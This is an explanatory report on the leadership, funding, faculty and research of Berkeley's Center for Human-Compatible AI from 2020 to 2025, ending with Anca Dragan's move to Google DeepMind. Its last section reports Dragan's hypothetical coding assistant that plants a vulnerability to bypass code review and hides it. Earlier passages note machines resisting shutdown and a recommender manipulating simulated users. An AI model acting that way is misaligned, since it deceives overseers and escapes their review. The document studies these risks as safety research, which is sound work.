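# The people of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2020 to 2025: leadership, faculty investigators and affiliates

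## What the center is and how Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg ran it

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its members work on how to build artificial intelligence (AI) that acts for people's benefit and stays under their control, even once machines match or exceed human decision-making. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded CHAI in August 2016 and still directs it. The center is part of Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's larger AI laboratory, and has also had groups of investigators at the University of Michigan and Cornell University. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on the risks of advanced AI, provided CHAI's starting funds of $5,555,550 over five years, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*.

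CHAI's members object to how AI researchers usually set up a problem. In the usual approach, which Russell calls the standard model, someone writes down an objective and the machine pursues it as though it were complete and correct. In one of Russell's examples, a passenger asks a driverless car to get to the airport as fast as possible. A standard-model car would pursue only speed, ignoring red lights and the passenger's nausea unless an engineer had included them in the objective. CHAI's alternative is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan set out in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, represented by θ. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution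 from what the person says and does. A car designed this way would treat both the request to go "as fast as possible" and a hand reaching for the stop button as evidence about what the passenger wants.

An example shows why such a machine would accept the stop button. Suppose the car's software gives a shortcut an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the passenger and a 20% chance of costing 20. Taking the shortcut without allowing a veto is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Letting the passenger veto it is worth 8, because the veto removes the bad case. The advantage vanishes if the passenger judges badly enough, or if the machine is already certain. Russell (2020) conceded in *Progress Report* that a machine that has wrongly become sure of human preferences can still resist shutdown. He was still arguing against such certainty in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими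 інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview with The Information, Russell called perfectly aligned machines an unattainable goal and regretted having introduced the word "alignment" in 2014.

### How large it was

In September 2020, by Russell's count, CHAI had 9 faculty investigators (the professors who lead its research), 18 affiliate faculty (scholars with a formal tie to CHAI who work elsewhere), around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and 5 staff, plus undergraduates and interns.

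The figures from April 2022 are best ignored. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reprints the earlier headcount paragraph word for word, along with surrounding text that mentions the center's "first four years", though CHAI was by then in its sixth. The report also lists eight new affiliates, eight new graduate students and one new postdoc since mid-2020. Adding the eight new affiliates to the earlier 18 would give 26 if nobody had left, but even that total is doubtful because one of the eight, the author Brian Christian, had been an affiliate since early 2017 by the center's own earlier account.

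In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023*, Russell (2023) added three postdocs, four affiliates and two graduate students for the following year, without giving totals. No later progress report seems to exist. In November 2026, the "Annual Reports" menu on CHAI's website still listed only the May 2023 report (the menu appears, for instance, above the CHAI news item *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, 2025). The main record of who belonged from mid-2023 onward is therefore CHAI's staff directory, *Our People*, which is undated and mixes current entries with outdated ones. One professor's biography still describes a July 2018 move in the future tense.

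### The director and the executive director

Russell set the research direction. The 2020 plans all started from the assistance game. CHAI would extend it to many people and many machines, rebuild branches of AI such as search and planning to work with an uncertain objective, and then show industry a product improved by this approach, perhaps a recommender system or a personal assistant. Russell's strategy for persuading other researchers was to aim CHAI's papers at the most selective mainstream conferences, so that the work would not stay within a small AI safety community, and to include the argument in the 2020 edition of the textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use.

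Supervision was a large part of Russell's job. He taught graduate courses on human-compatible AI, one of them with two philosophers and an economist, and advised doctoral students alongside Dragan and Abbeel. CHAI lists seven research fellows, most of them postdocs, and five of the seven work with Russell or have him as their mentor.

The center's public outreach also grew a great deal over these years. Russell gave 29 invited talks in the 18 months to the end of 2021. They included the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series that began in 1948 and had never before been given by a computer scientist. He delivered them in four British cities in November 2021 and put the broadcast audience in the tens of millions. For the year to spring 2023, the center reported "hundreds" of talks and media appearances. Many of these came after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale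 risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Russell signed it and spent much of April explaining why on CNN, on public radio and in newspapers from London to Beijing.

Russell also spent time with government officials, listing meetings at 10 Downing Street and the British Foreign Office, meetings with the staff of three US senators, and repeated calls with negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. The center said he was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, onto the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text put the recommender systems of very large platforms on that list, but lawmakers dropped them from the version they adopted in 2024.

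In 2022 Russell took on a second directorship at Berkeley, as the first head of the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which involves the public in ethical questions about new science. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist, later became co-director. The Kavli Foundation, which backs the center, announced her appointment in *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director*.

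Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, came from industry. Nitzberg completed a Harvard PhD on computer vision and human perception in 1991, then built companies in several fields. The last was Blindsight, which made assistive technology for people with low vision. Amazon's A9 bought Blindsight, and Nitzberg stayed on as director of computer vision products before moving to Berkeley.

CHAI lists Nitzberg's career history and titles, executive director of CHAI and head of strategic outreach for BAIR, but not the duties of the job. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore conference on AI, describes Nitzberg as "founding" executive director and an adviser to government and industry. Only The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*, a page on a career-profile site, describes the work itself, which it lists as overseeing operations and strategic direction since February 2017 and advising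 on policy. That fits the titles, but it is secondhand. It seems safe to infer that Nitzberg ran the organization and shared the outreach, while Russell was responsible for the research. The center's progress reports don't cover how the two divided fundraising, hiring or the budget.

Russell and Nitzberg both appear to have kept their posts in 2025 and 2026. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still listed Russell as CHAI's director in July 2026, and the center's own site still listed Nitzberg as executive director in September 2026. The center was still active that year, when it invited about 250 people to a retreat (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). The one real change is that Nitzberg took on a second post. *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on the website of the research company FAR.AI, also lists him as interim executive director of the International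 Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and The Org dates that appointment to October 2024.

### The staff below them

Russell and Nitzberg led a small staff. Between 2020 and 2023, the balance of the staff's work shifted from building a research community toward policy and recommender systems.

Caroline Jeanmaire, director of strategic research and partnerships from 2019 to 2021, managed the center's outside relations and studied how countries might coordinate on AI safety. Jeanmaire also wrote a report for the World Economic Forum with Russell and the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind on what a good economy might look like once machines do most of today's work. Jeanmaire then left for a doctorate in public policy at Oxford. Nobody on the current staff list has the title of director of strategic research and partnerships.

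According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Andrew Critch took leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organization in Berkeley, to help launch CHAI, and became its first research scientist in March 2018. That autumn, Critch and Russell taught a course on the safety of advanced AI. In 2020, Critch and David Krueger wrote a long survey of research directions relevant to human extinction. Critch now holds the CHAI post part-time and spends most working hours as chief executive of the company Encultured AI.

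Jonathan Stray, a computer scientist and former Associated Press editor, arrived as a visiting scholar in April 2021 and became a full-time senior scientist in April 2022. (The April 2022 report also gives August 2022 as the hiring date, which cannot be right in a document from April; a year later, Russell gave the date as April.) Stray studies recommender systems and, with scholars and advocates outside CHAI, wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court in a case about whether platforms are liable for what they recommend. Stray and the co-authors argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, regardless of the type of algorithm it used. They feared that if lawmakers and courts penalized one type of algorithm, they would discourage companies from inventing better ones.

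Brian Judge, a political scientist with a Berkeley doctorate, followed as a full-time policy fellow in May 2022. Two research associates, Julia Morris and Livia Morris, worked on AI policy and legislation, and a research engineer, Ian Baker, joined Stray's project. Sarah Otis is assistant director, though CHAI gives no dates or description for the post. Rosie Campbell, who came from the BBC's research department, had held the same post from October 2017.

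### Who paid

CHAI is funded mainly by gifts, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been by far the largest donor on record. A small supplement for students and postdocs, $200,000 over two years, followed the founding grant, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The large renewal came in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

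Open Philanthropy's website lists that renewal as $11,955,246 over five years. The funder says it updated the amount in April 2024, which probably explains why other sources give about $11.4 million. The three grants to the university total about $17.7 million.

The renewal raised the center's yearly income from this source from roughly $1.1 million to $2.4 million. This was still well short of what Russell had in mind in 2016, when he told Open Philanthropy that a fully funded center might grow to spend around $7 million a year. Other money came from the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust in Britain and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, all of which CHAI thanks as sponsors on its *About* page. Government provided little of the funding, and the center held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with support from the US National Science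 Foundation. Counted from its award date, the five-year renewal ran out in January 2026.

Some of the support bypassed the university and went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity that Critch helped start. BERI employs staff and provides services for university research groups, and Open Philanthropy gave it a series of grants for its work with CHAI. One grant provided $705,000 over two years, partly for machine learning researchers employed by BERI. Open Philanthropy said another, of $1,126,160, was for BERI to set up a computing cluster for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to maintain it. A third pays stipends and computing costs for CHAI's interns. Open Philanthropy first set it at $500,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, an aggregator's copy of the funder's text, lists it at $1,050,000 after an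 update in May 2025.

BERI, a charity outside the university, also employs Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales. Gonzales works within CHAI and handles travel, events and press. CHAI says the job's main purpose is to support Russell's research and advocacy on AI safety.

### How much rested on Russell

The closest thing to an outside assessment of CHAI's dependence on Russell is Open Philanthropy's case for the founding grant, which relied heavily on him personally. The grantmaker knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it valued Russell's communication skills and reputation in the field. It also understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to offer that soon. It estimated a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million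 a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the grantmaker's technical advisers.

A backer made that judgment before the center existed and saw the reliance on Russell as a reason to give. No independent evaluation of the reliance as a weakness seems to have appeared since. Russell and the staff do not address the question in their progress reports.

According to the center's own list, between 12 and 27 April 2023 Russell gave a keynote in the Netherlands, met a congressman and the staff of three senators, spoke at an OECD conference, testified to a House of Lords committee and gave another keynote for the World Economic Forum. This was in the middle of a teaching semester, and he was also directing the Kavli Center. His schedule presumably left less time for postdocs and students who depended on him as their only adviser.

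The research depended less on Russell than the funder's reasoning implies. In 2020 Russell and the staff listed 23 books and papers as the center's specific outputs, excluding those of the Michigan and Cornell groups. Dragan is a named author on 14 of them and Russell on 9, including five that name both. These counts don't show who had the ideas, but they suggest that the Berkeley group could produce work without Russell on every paper. They also suggest what CHAI stood to lose when Dragan took a post at Google DeepMind in 2024.

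Stray and Judge gave the center policy work that did not require Russell's involvement, but nobody else at CHAI had nearly as much access to ministers, broadcasters and donors as he did. He also has no obvious stand-in, since Nitzberg now divides his week between two organizations and none of the professors on the center's people page has the title of deputy director.

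## The faculty investigators at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton

Nine professors led CHAI's research in 2020, and six of them worked outside Berkeley. Russell gave the number that year without naming all nine. When Open Philanthropy announced the founding grant in 2016, it named Russell and seven co-investigators and collaborators. These eight and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, whom Russell described in 2020 as a CHAI principal investigator, are probably the nine, since all the founding members still appear in the center's 2020 list of publications. Lombrozo was based at Princeton with Tom Griffiths, one of the original seven.

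| Investigator | University | Field | Founding list, 2016 | Count of nine, 2020 | People page, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Foundations of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robot learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Human-robot interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Planning and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
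| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Causality, game theory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Markets and strategic agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Griffiths | Princeton (Berkeley in 2016) | Human cognition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tania Lombrozo | Princeton (formerly Berkeley) | Human reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
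| Emma Pierson | Berkeley | Inequality and healthcare | No | No | Yes |
| Serina Chang | Berkeley | Public health and social science | No | No | Yes |

### What each of them brought

When CHAI opened, Abbeel had worked for more than a decade on apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations. His algorithms flew helicopters through stunts that only exceptional human pilots can manage, and his group built the first robot system that could reliably pick up and fold a crumpled piece of laundry. He is a named author on six of the 23 works that Russell listed as the center's specific outputs in 2020, each time with Dragan.

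Griffiths and Lombrozo study people. Their work is useful for assistance games because the machine infers what someone wants from what they do, and people often act against their own preferences. Griffiths compares human choices with the best choices available to a mind with limited time and memory. If a driver takes the first free parking space and walks ten minutes, a machine that ignored the effort of searching would infer that the driver likes walking. Lombrozo studies learning, reasoning and decision-making, combining psychological experiments with the tools of analytic philosophy.

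At Cornell, Halpern worked on how to define causation, on blame within groups, and on game theory. One of his ideas, the "translucent" player, bears on whether independent machines could cooperate. Game theorists usually assume that a player can switch from cooperating to cheating without the other player noticing in time. A translucent player expects that the other may notice. Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating a cooperator, and 1 for mutual cheating. If the other player would notice and retaliate with probability p, cheating yields 5 − 4p points on average, so cooperation is at least as good when p is one half or more. Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist from Brussels, visited CHAI and worked with Michael Dennis, one of the center's doctoral students, on how translucent players relate to commitment devices.

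Selman specializes in planning and efficient reasoning. The Cornell news release *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* (Steele, 2016) described a project funded by Elon Musk in which Selman worked on making self-driving cars safer. One question in the project was how a car should decide whether overtaking a slower vehicle is worth the risk.

The two Michigan investigators were Wellman and Singh Baveja. Wellman studies automated markets, including how traders manipulate them, and the game theory of computer security. That experience is relevant to a later stage of Russell's program, in which many machines act for people with conflicting interests. Singh Baveja, who publishes as Satinder Singh, specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

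### What membership meant

Investigators did not have to work at Berkeley. Selman, at Cornell, and Wellman, at Michigan, are core faculty, while several Berkeley professors, including the security researcher Dawn Song and the roboticist Ken Goldberg, are only affiliates. The investigators also did not have to join a single research program. In 2020 Russell called Michigan and Cornell "branches" of the center, but a few pages later he called them "satellite groups" and did not count their work among the center's specific outputs. He did not call Princeton a branch, although both investigators there had come from Berkeley.

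The branches do not seem to have had their own CHAI budgets. Open Philanthropy made the founding grant to UC Berkeley and named no separate sum for Cornell or Michigan. The 2021 renewal also went to Berkeley, for research and student training, according to Good Ventures. Berkeley may have passed some of the money on, as universities often do in joint projects, but neither funder describes a transfer.

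Student training centered on Berkeley. In 2020 Russell said that he, Dragan, Abbeel and Critch advised CHAI's students, with help from affiliates and older students. The center also held its two weekly seminars and its own graduate courses at Berkeley. Students elsewhere could come as visitors or interns. CHAI lists Oliver Richardson, a Cornell doctoral student of Halpern's, as a former intern who worked with the Berkeley student Adam Gleave on interpreting reward functions, the formulas that score a learning program's performance.

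The main shared meeting was the annual workshop, which drew people from the wider field, not just the branches, and grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020. In their 2020 and 2022 reports, Russell and the staff describe no regular meetings at Cornell or Michigan.

The publications show the same divide. An appendix to the 2020 report includes 27 works by Halpern, 11 by Wellman, five by Singh and one by Selman. None of the 44 has a Berkeley investigator as a co-author, and none is by investigators from both Cornell and Michigan. Some are far from CHAI's central question, such as a paper on how networked computers can elect a leader. The staff seem to have included much of what these professors were publishing anyway. Cornell had expected more collaboration in 2016, when Steele wrote that Selman and Halpern would begin by working with scientists at Berkeley and Michigan.

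Griffiths was much closer to the Berkeley group. He co-wrote seven works in the same appendix with Russell, Dragan or Abbeel, four of them from 2019 or 2020. He also advised Vael Gates, a Berkeley doctoral student who graduated in 2021, after Griffiths had left for Princeton. Lombrozo has no works on the list. That doesn't show her membership was nominal, because co-authorship leaves out advice, talks and conversations. But the difference suggests that personal history mattered more to collaboration than the title of investigator.

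### Michigan: learning what a person always cares about

A paper from the Michigan branch shows that the sites could work separately on similar subjects. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) asked how a machine could learn a person's lasting values from a series of different tasks. In their example, a self-driving car is given the reward for each task, such as parallel parking, but must learn the driver's general standards, such as not boxing in neighboring cars. The driver wants behavior that scores well on the sum of the two.

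Watching someone do one task can never settle what those standards are, because infinitely many sets of values would produce the same behavior. But Amin and colleagues proved that a machine could learn them quickly if it could choose the tasks. Suppose a situation is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. In their method, the machine offers a choice between staying in it and leaving for something worth 0. If the person stays, the value is at least 0, so the machine adds a penalty of 0.5 for staying and watches again. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, so ten narrow it to about 0.002. The machine can do this for every situation at once.

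In the harder version, the machine has no control over which tasks it gets, and they may come in the least helpful order. The machine acts on its best guess, and the person gives a demonstration only when the result falls short by more than a set tolerance. Amin and colleagues proved that the total number of such mistakes stays below a fixed limit, however many tasks follow. The limit grows in proportion to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features that describe a situation and ε is the tolerance. Doubling the number of features raises the limit a little more than fourfold. Tightening the tolerance has a much smaller effect. With ten features, cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit by only a third.

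In the proof, the machine keeps a region containing all the values the person might still hold, and acts as though the center were correct. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a cut through the center. The machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around what is left. With ten features, every mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4%, so the machine can make only a limited number of mistakes before the region is small enough for its choices to satisfy the person.

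The problem they studied is very close to the assistance game, but the three researchers worked at Google and Michigan, and their paper grew out of an unpublished one that Amin and Singh wrote in 2016, the year CHAI opened. The guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that people demonstrate the best possible behavior and never change their values. Griffiths has spent much of his career studying how people fall short of the best possible behavior, and a joint paper between Michigan and Princeton would have been a natural next step.

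### Berkeley and Princeton: cooking with a partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), the joint Berkeley and Princeton paper, tested machines with real people. Carroll, Shah and Ho wrote it with Griffiths, Abbeel, Dragan and the Berkeley computer scientist Sanjit Seshia. They built a simple environment based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves.

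A common way to train an agent for such a game is to let it play with copies of itself, but the copies develop habits that suit only each other. For example, they might always pass on the left in a narrow kitchen, and then a person who steps to the right will block them. Carroll and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate human play. They found that agents trained with partners like themselves did very well when paired with themselves, but did significantly worse with the human model than agents trained to play with it.

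The pattern was the same with real players, though it was weaker. The advantage came from agents that adapted to what their partner was doing. In an experiment with a planning program, a model of human behavior helped only when it exactly matched the human the program was playing with. Nobody has an exact model of a real person, so this limits how far the finding supports building such models into planners.

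Russell counted the paper among the center's first assistance games with real humans. Strictly, it covers only part of one. Both cooks know from the start that soups earn points, so the machine has to predict what its partner will do but doesn't have to learn what the partner wants. The result still supports CHAI's case for studying how people actually behave, because the agents that assumed a partner like themselves failed.

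The kitchen stayed in use longer than the particular agents. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes it as widely used in research on cooperation between people and AI, and adds on-screen arrows showing the human player where the machine is about to go. In the human study for *CooT* (2025), participants played seven games with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

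### Cornell: puzzles with a known goal

Selman's best-documented contribution to CHAI is about planning, not human preferences. In the game Sokoban, a player must push every box onto a goal square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a solution may take hundreds of pushes. A program learning by trial and error gets no reward until the last box is in place, which almost never happens by chance.

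In *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021) made easier puzzles from hard ones by keeping only some of the boxes and goals. Their program chose which puzzles to practice on by keeping a running score for each, from 0 (always failed) to 1 (always solved), and favoring those whose latest result differed most from that score. Solving a puzzle with a score of 0.1 gave it a priority of 0.9², or 0.81, while solving one with a score of 0.9 gave it only 0.01. The program therefore spent its time on puzzles at the limit of its ability. It chose each push by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does.

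The test used 3,362 puzzles, including 225 that the best existing programs had never solved. A basic version that picked its practice at random solved 30 of those 225. A better network and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar positions raised the total to 72, and choosing practice by difficulty raised it to 115. When Feng and colleagues trained one network on all the unsolved puzzles together, it solved 146. Adding the other 3,137 puzzles as practice, without their solutions, raised the total to 179, or 80% of the 225.

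This was a large advance in planning, but it is clearly within the standard model that Russell wants to replace. The center still credited the work to itself. In 2022 Russell listed it with two other papers by CHAI members that *Science* had covered in an article on AI systems that design their own lessons. One was by Russell, Critch and Dennis, and the other was by Abbeel. So three groups within the center were pursuing the same idea at about the same time, and no two investigators shared a paper.

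### Who came and who left

Abbeel won the 2021 ACM Prize in Computing, which CHAI described as the most prestigious mid-career award in computer science. In August 2024 Amazon announced that it had hired him and two fellow founders of Covariant, which makes AI for warehouse robots. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that Abbeel would lead the company's research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Dragan had by then taken her post at Google DeepMind, so two of Russell's three original co-investigators at Berkeley had large responsibilities at AI companies by the end of 2025. CHAI still lists Abbeel as a Berkeley professor and mentions his year at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, but not Amazon.

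The two new investigators, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, are both at Berkeley. Pierson uses data science to study inequality and healthcare, and Chang uses AI and network methods to study human behavior and public health. Russell did not include either among the center's additions in May 2023. Pierson's entry on the people page invites students to apply in fall 2024, so it probably dates from that year or shortly before. Neither entry mentions assistance games or the control of advanced AI. Their arrival broadens the faculty's work toward present-day social uses of AI. It makes up in number for the time that Abbeel and Dragan now give to industry, but the new investigators work on different subjects.

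Halpern is not on the September 2026 list, and CHAI gives no reason there. The page lists ten investigators: five at Berkeley, two each at Michigan and Princeton, and Selman at Cornell. In 2020, three of the nine investigators were at Berkeley.

These totals depend on the accuracy of the page, and parts of it are years out of date. Lombrozo's biography still describes a July 2018 move in the future tense, and its heading places her at Berkeley, not Princeton. Chang appears as an assistant professor in the heading of her entry but as a current postdoc at Microsoft Research in the text. The affiliate Moritz Hardt appears as a director at a Max Planck institute in the heading and as an assistant professor at Berkeley in the text. Pavel Czempin appears among both the current and the former interns.

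Yet the same page includes a doctoral student who started in fall 2025. The staff evidently add people and change some headings without rewriting the older biographies. When a heading and a biography conflict, the heading is usually more reliable, though Lombrozo's heading is wrong. A name on the page shows that CHAI once counted that person as a member, but it is weak evidence that the person was still active in 2025.

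## Anca Dragan's move from Berkeley to Google DeepMind

Dragan's entry on the people page is also out of date. CHAI describes her as an associate professor who runs Berkeley's InterACT Lab, which designs algorithms for robots that work around people. The entry has no mention of Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models and where she leads the work on safety and alignment.

Dragan trained as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. One of her doctoral projects was a robot that used a camera to track her movements and predict which object she wanted it to pick up. At Berkeley she founded InterACT, helped found BAIR and became one of CHAI's original investigators. She co-taught the center's first course in 2016 and advised many of its students, including Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the assistance-game paper.

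She also co-wrote several of the papers that define CHAI's approach. "The Off-Switch Game" states the stop-button argument mathematically. "Inverse Reward Design" is about what a robot should do when it meets something its designers never considered. Suppose they tested it only on grass and dirt, and it now finds lava on the shortest route. A standard-model robot would cross the lava because its objective doesn't penalize doing so. A robot using inverse reward design treats the written objective as evidence of what the designers wanted in the places they had in mind. That evidence doesn't show whether lava is harmful, so a cautious robot goes around it.

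### What a machine should optimize

When Dragan was a graduate student, roboticists kept objectives simple and worked mostly on getting robots to complete a task at all. She came to think that choosing the objective was the harder problem, and this began to worry her more when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Unlike driving, Go has a clear definition of winning. Dragan spent one day a week for six years at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, gives examples of what is hard to define in driving, such as passenger comfort, or when a car may cross a double line.

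A machine can learn its objective from people instead of having it written down. People reveal what they want in many ways, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two results, pushing a robot's arm away or switching the robot off. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan showed how a machine can interpret all of these with one rule. Each is a choice from a set of options, and the person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

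Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop, and the person can either let it continue or push its arm onto a longer path around the desk. If the person is worried about the laptop, the longer path is worth 2 and the short one 0. With β = 1, the chance of a push is then e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 88%. If the person is not worried, the longer path is worth 0 and the short one 1, so the chance of a push is about 27%. If the robot started with even odds, a push should raise its estimate of the chance that the person is worried to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If the robot assumed β = 3 instead, the same push would raise its estimate to about 95%.

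People need not be aware that they are choosing, which is why the title includes the word "implicit." One of Dragan's favorite examples is a robot sent to clean a room containing a house of cards. A house of cards survives only if people are careful around it, so the robot can infer from its existence that they want it left alone. Jeon and colleagues also pointed out that a robot can learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it probably thinks something is badly wrong.

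The weak point is β, because a robot that overestimates it will read too much into a clumsy push. In a 2023 paper on several kinds of feedback, Gaurav Ghosal, Dragan and colleagues found that overestimating people's rationality could badly damage what a machine learned, and that fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback helped. But the rule still treats mistakes as random noise around the right answer, when many human mistakes are consistently in one direction.

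Preferences can also change under a machine's influence. Micah Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to move people toward tastes that are easy to satisfy. The researchers simulated users whose preferences drifted in response to what the system showed them. They trained a neural network on records of the users' past choices to predict how preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed. They then chose a baseline of "safe" change, such as how users would change without the system's interference, and penalized the recommender for straying from it.

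In the simulations, the network did well at predicting users' preferences and their responses to new recommenders. A recommender trained only for long-run engagement manipulated the users, while one trained with the penalty avoided this and still kept them engaged. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the predictions against their true preferences, which no company can do with real people. Someone also has to decide which changes count as safe, since this can't be determined mathematically.

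### The new organization at DeepMind

Dragan lectured on these problems at Berkeley on 4 October 2023. She compared a badly specified reward to the spell in Disney's *Fantasia* that makes a broom fetch water but doesn't specify when it should stop. Brown's *AI agents that do what we want*, the University of California's account of the lecture, described her as a Berkeley professor and CHAI investigator and did not mention DeepMind. She probably started there later in 2023, since she said in her October 2024 talk that she had held the job for almost a year.

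DeepMind announced its AI Safety and Alignment organization, led by Dragan, on 21 February 2024. In *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment*, Wiggers reported for the technology news site TechCrunch that the organization combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers. One new team, based in the United States, would work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that can do any task a person can. It would work alongside Scalable Alignment, a London team already studying how to control superintelligent systems. Other teams built safeguards into Gemini. Their first priorities included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and keeping the models from amplifying bias. Google would not say how many people it planned to hire.

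Dragan describes the remit in similar terms. In her speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, she says she leads teams responsible for the safety of current Gemini models and for ensuring that safety keeps pace as the models become more capable. The work includes helping models understand human preferences, making them harder to attack and enabling people to oversee them. In the 2024 talk, she said she spent much of her time explaining the risks to Google executives and to other companies.

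Dragan told Wiggers that DeepMind would "soon" commit to a framework for evaluating the risks of its models. Google released its Frontier Safety Framework that May, as Albergotti (2024) reported in *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations*. The framework sets out levels of dangerous capability and the protections the company expects to have in place at each.

### Two jobs, then leave

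Dragan at first divided her time between DeepMind and her Berkeley lab. Wiggers objected, suggesting that the new organization's director should work on the risks full time if they were as grave as its remit implied. He also thought her work for Waymo might draw disapproval because of the company's recent driving record.

Dragan answered that the two jobs complemented each other. Her lab had been studying how to align AI with human values in anticipation of more capable systems, and her doctorate had been about robots that infer human goals. She thought Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, had hired her partly for that research and partly for her view that present-day harms and catastrophic risks often call for the same technical remedies.

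This answers the question of subject matter well, but the objection was about hours. Dragan later removed most of that problem by taking leave from Berkeley. Her Underline biography, which carries a 2025 copyright notice, says she is "currently on leave" to run the DeepMind organization. She therefore stopped splitting her time sometime between February 2024 and 2025, though no public source seems to give the date. The biography also says she is still a co-PI of CHAI, so the leave did not end her formal membership.

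### How her views changed

In *Anca Dragan*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile that lists only her Berkeley post, Dragan said she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI "anytime soon". She still supported safety research, arguing that even a capable tool with a narrow purpose could have catastrophic side effects if its designers failed to anticipate them.

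By 2024 she was talking publicly about much larger risks. That May she and others, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Abbeel, published an article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. In August she was the guest on the Google DeepMind podcast episode *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), whose advertised questions included how to prevent existential threats.

Her October talk gives the fullest account of what had changed. In 2015 she had worried that a robot told to clean a room would lack the information that people cared about a house of cards in it. Language models largely removed that worry, since Gemini can predict that the person probably wants it left standing. She now worried that developers have no reliable way to turn such predictions into a model's goal. They still train models on human ratings, and the resulting goal may differ from what the same model could predict people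 want.

She thought asking the model directly was a promising approach, but did not think it was ready. In her example, someone asks a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if improving their lives were too costly. The model refuses when it has to explain its answer, because the happiness would be fake, but agrees when it has to answer only yes or no.

Dragan illustrated the danger with a coding assistant. Its trainers reward it when engineers accept and deploy its code, so it learns to get code deployed, including code with flaws that reviewers miss. Later the company assigns it to AI research and gives it wider permissions. The best way to get more code deployed may now be to plant a vulnerability that lets it bypass review. If the assistant can predict that people would object, it also has a reason to hide what it is doing. She thought a model that did not know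 it was misaligned would be easier to catch, because it would have no reason to hide anything.

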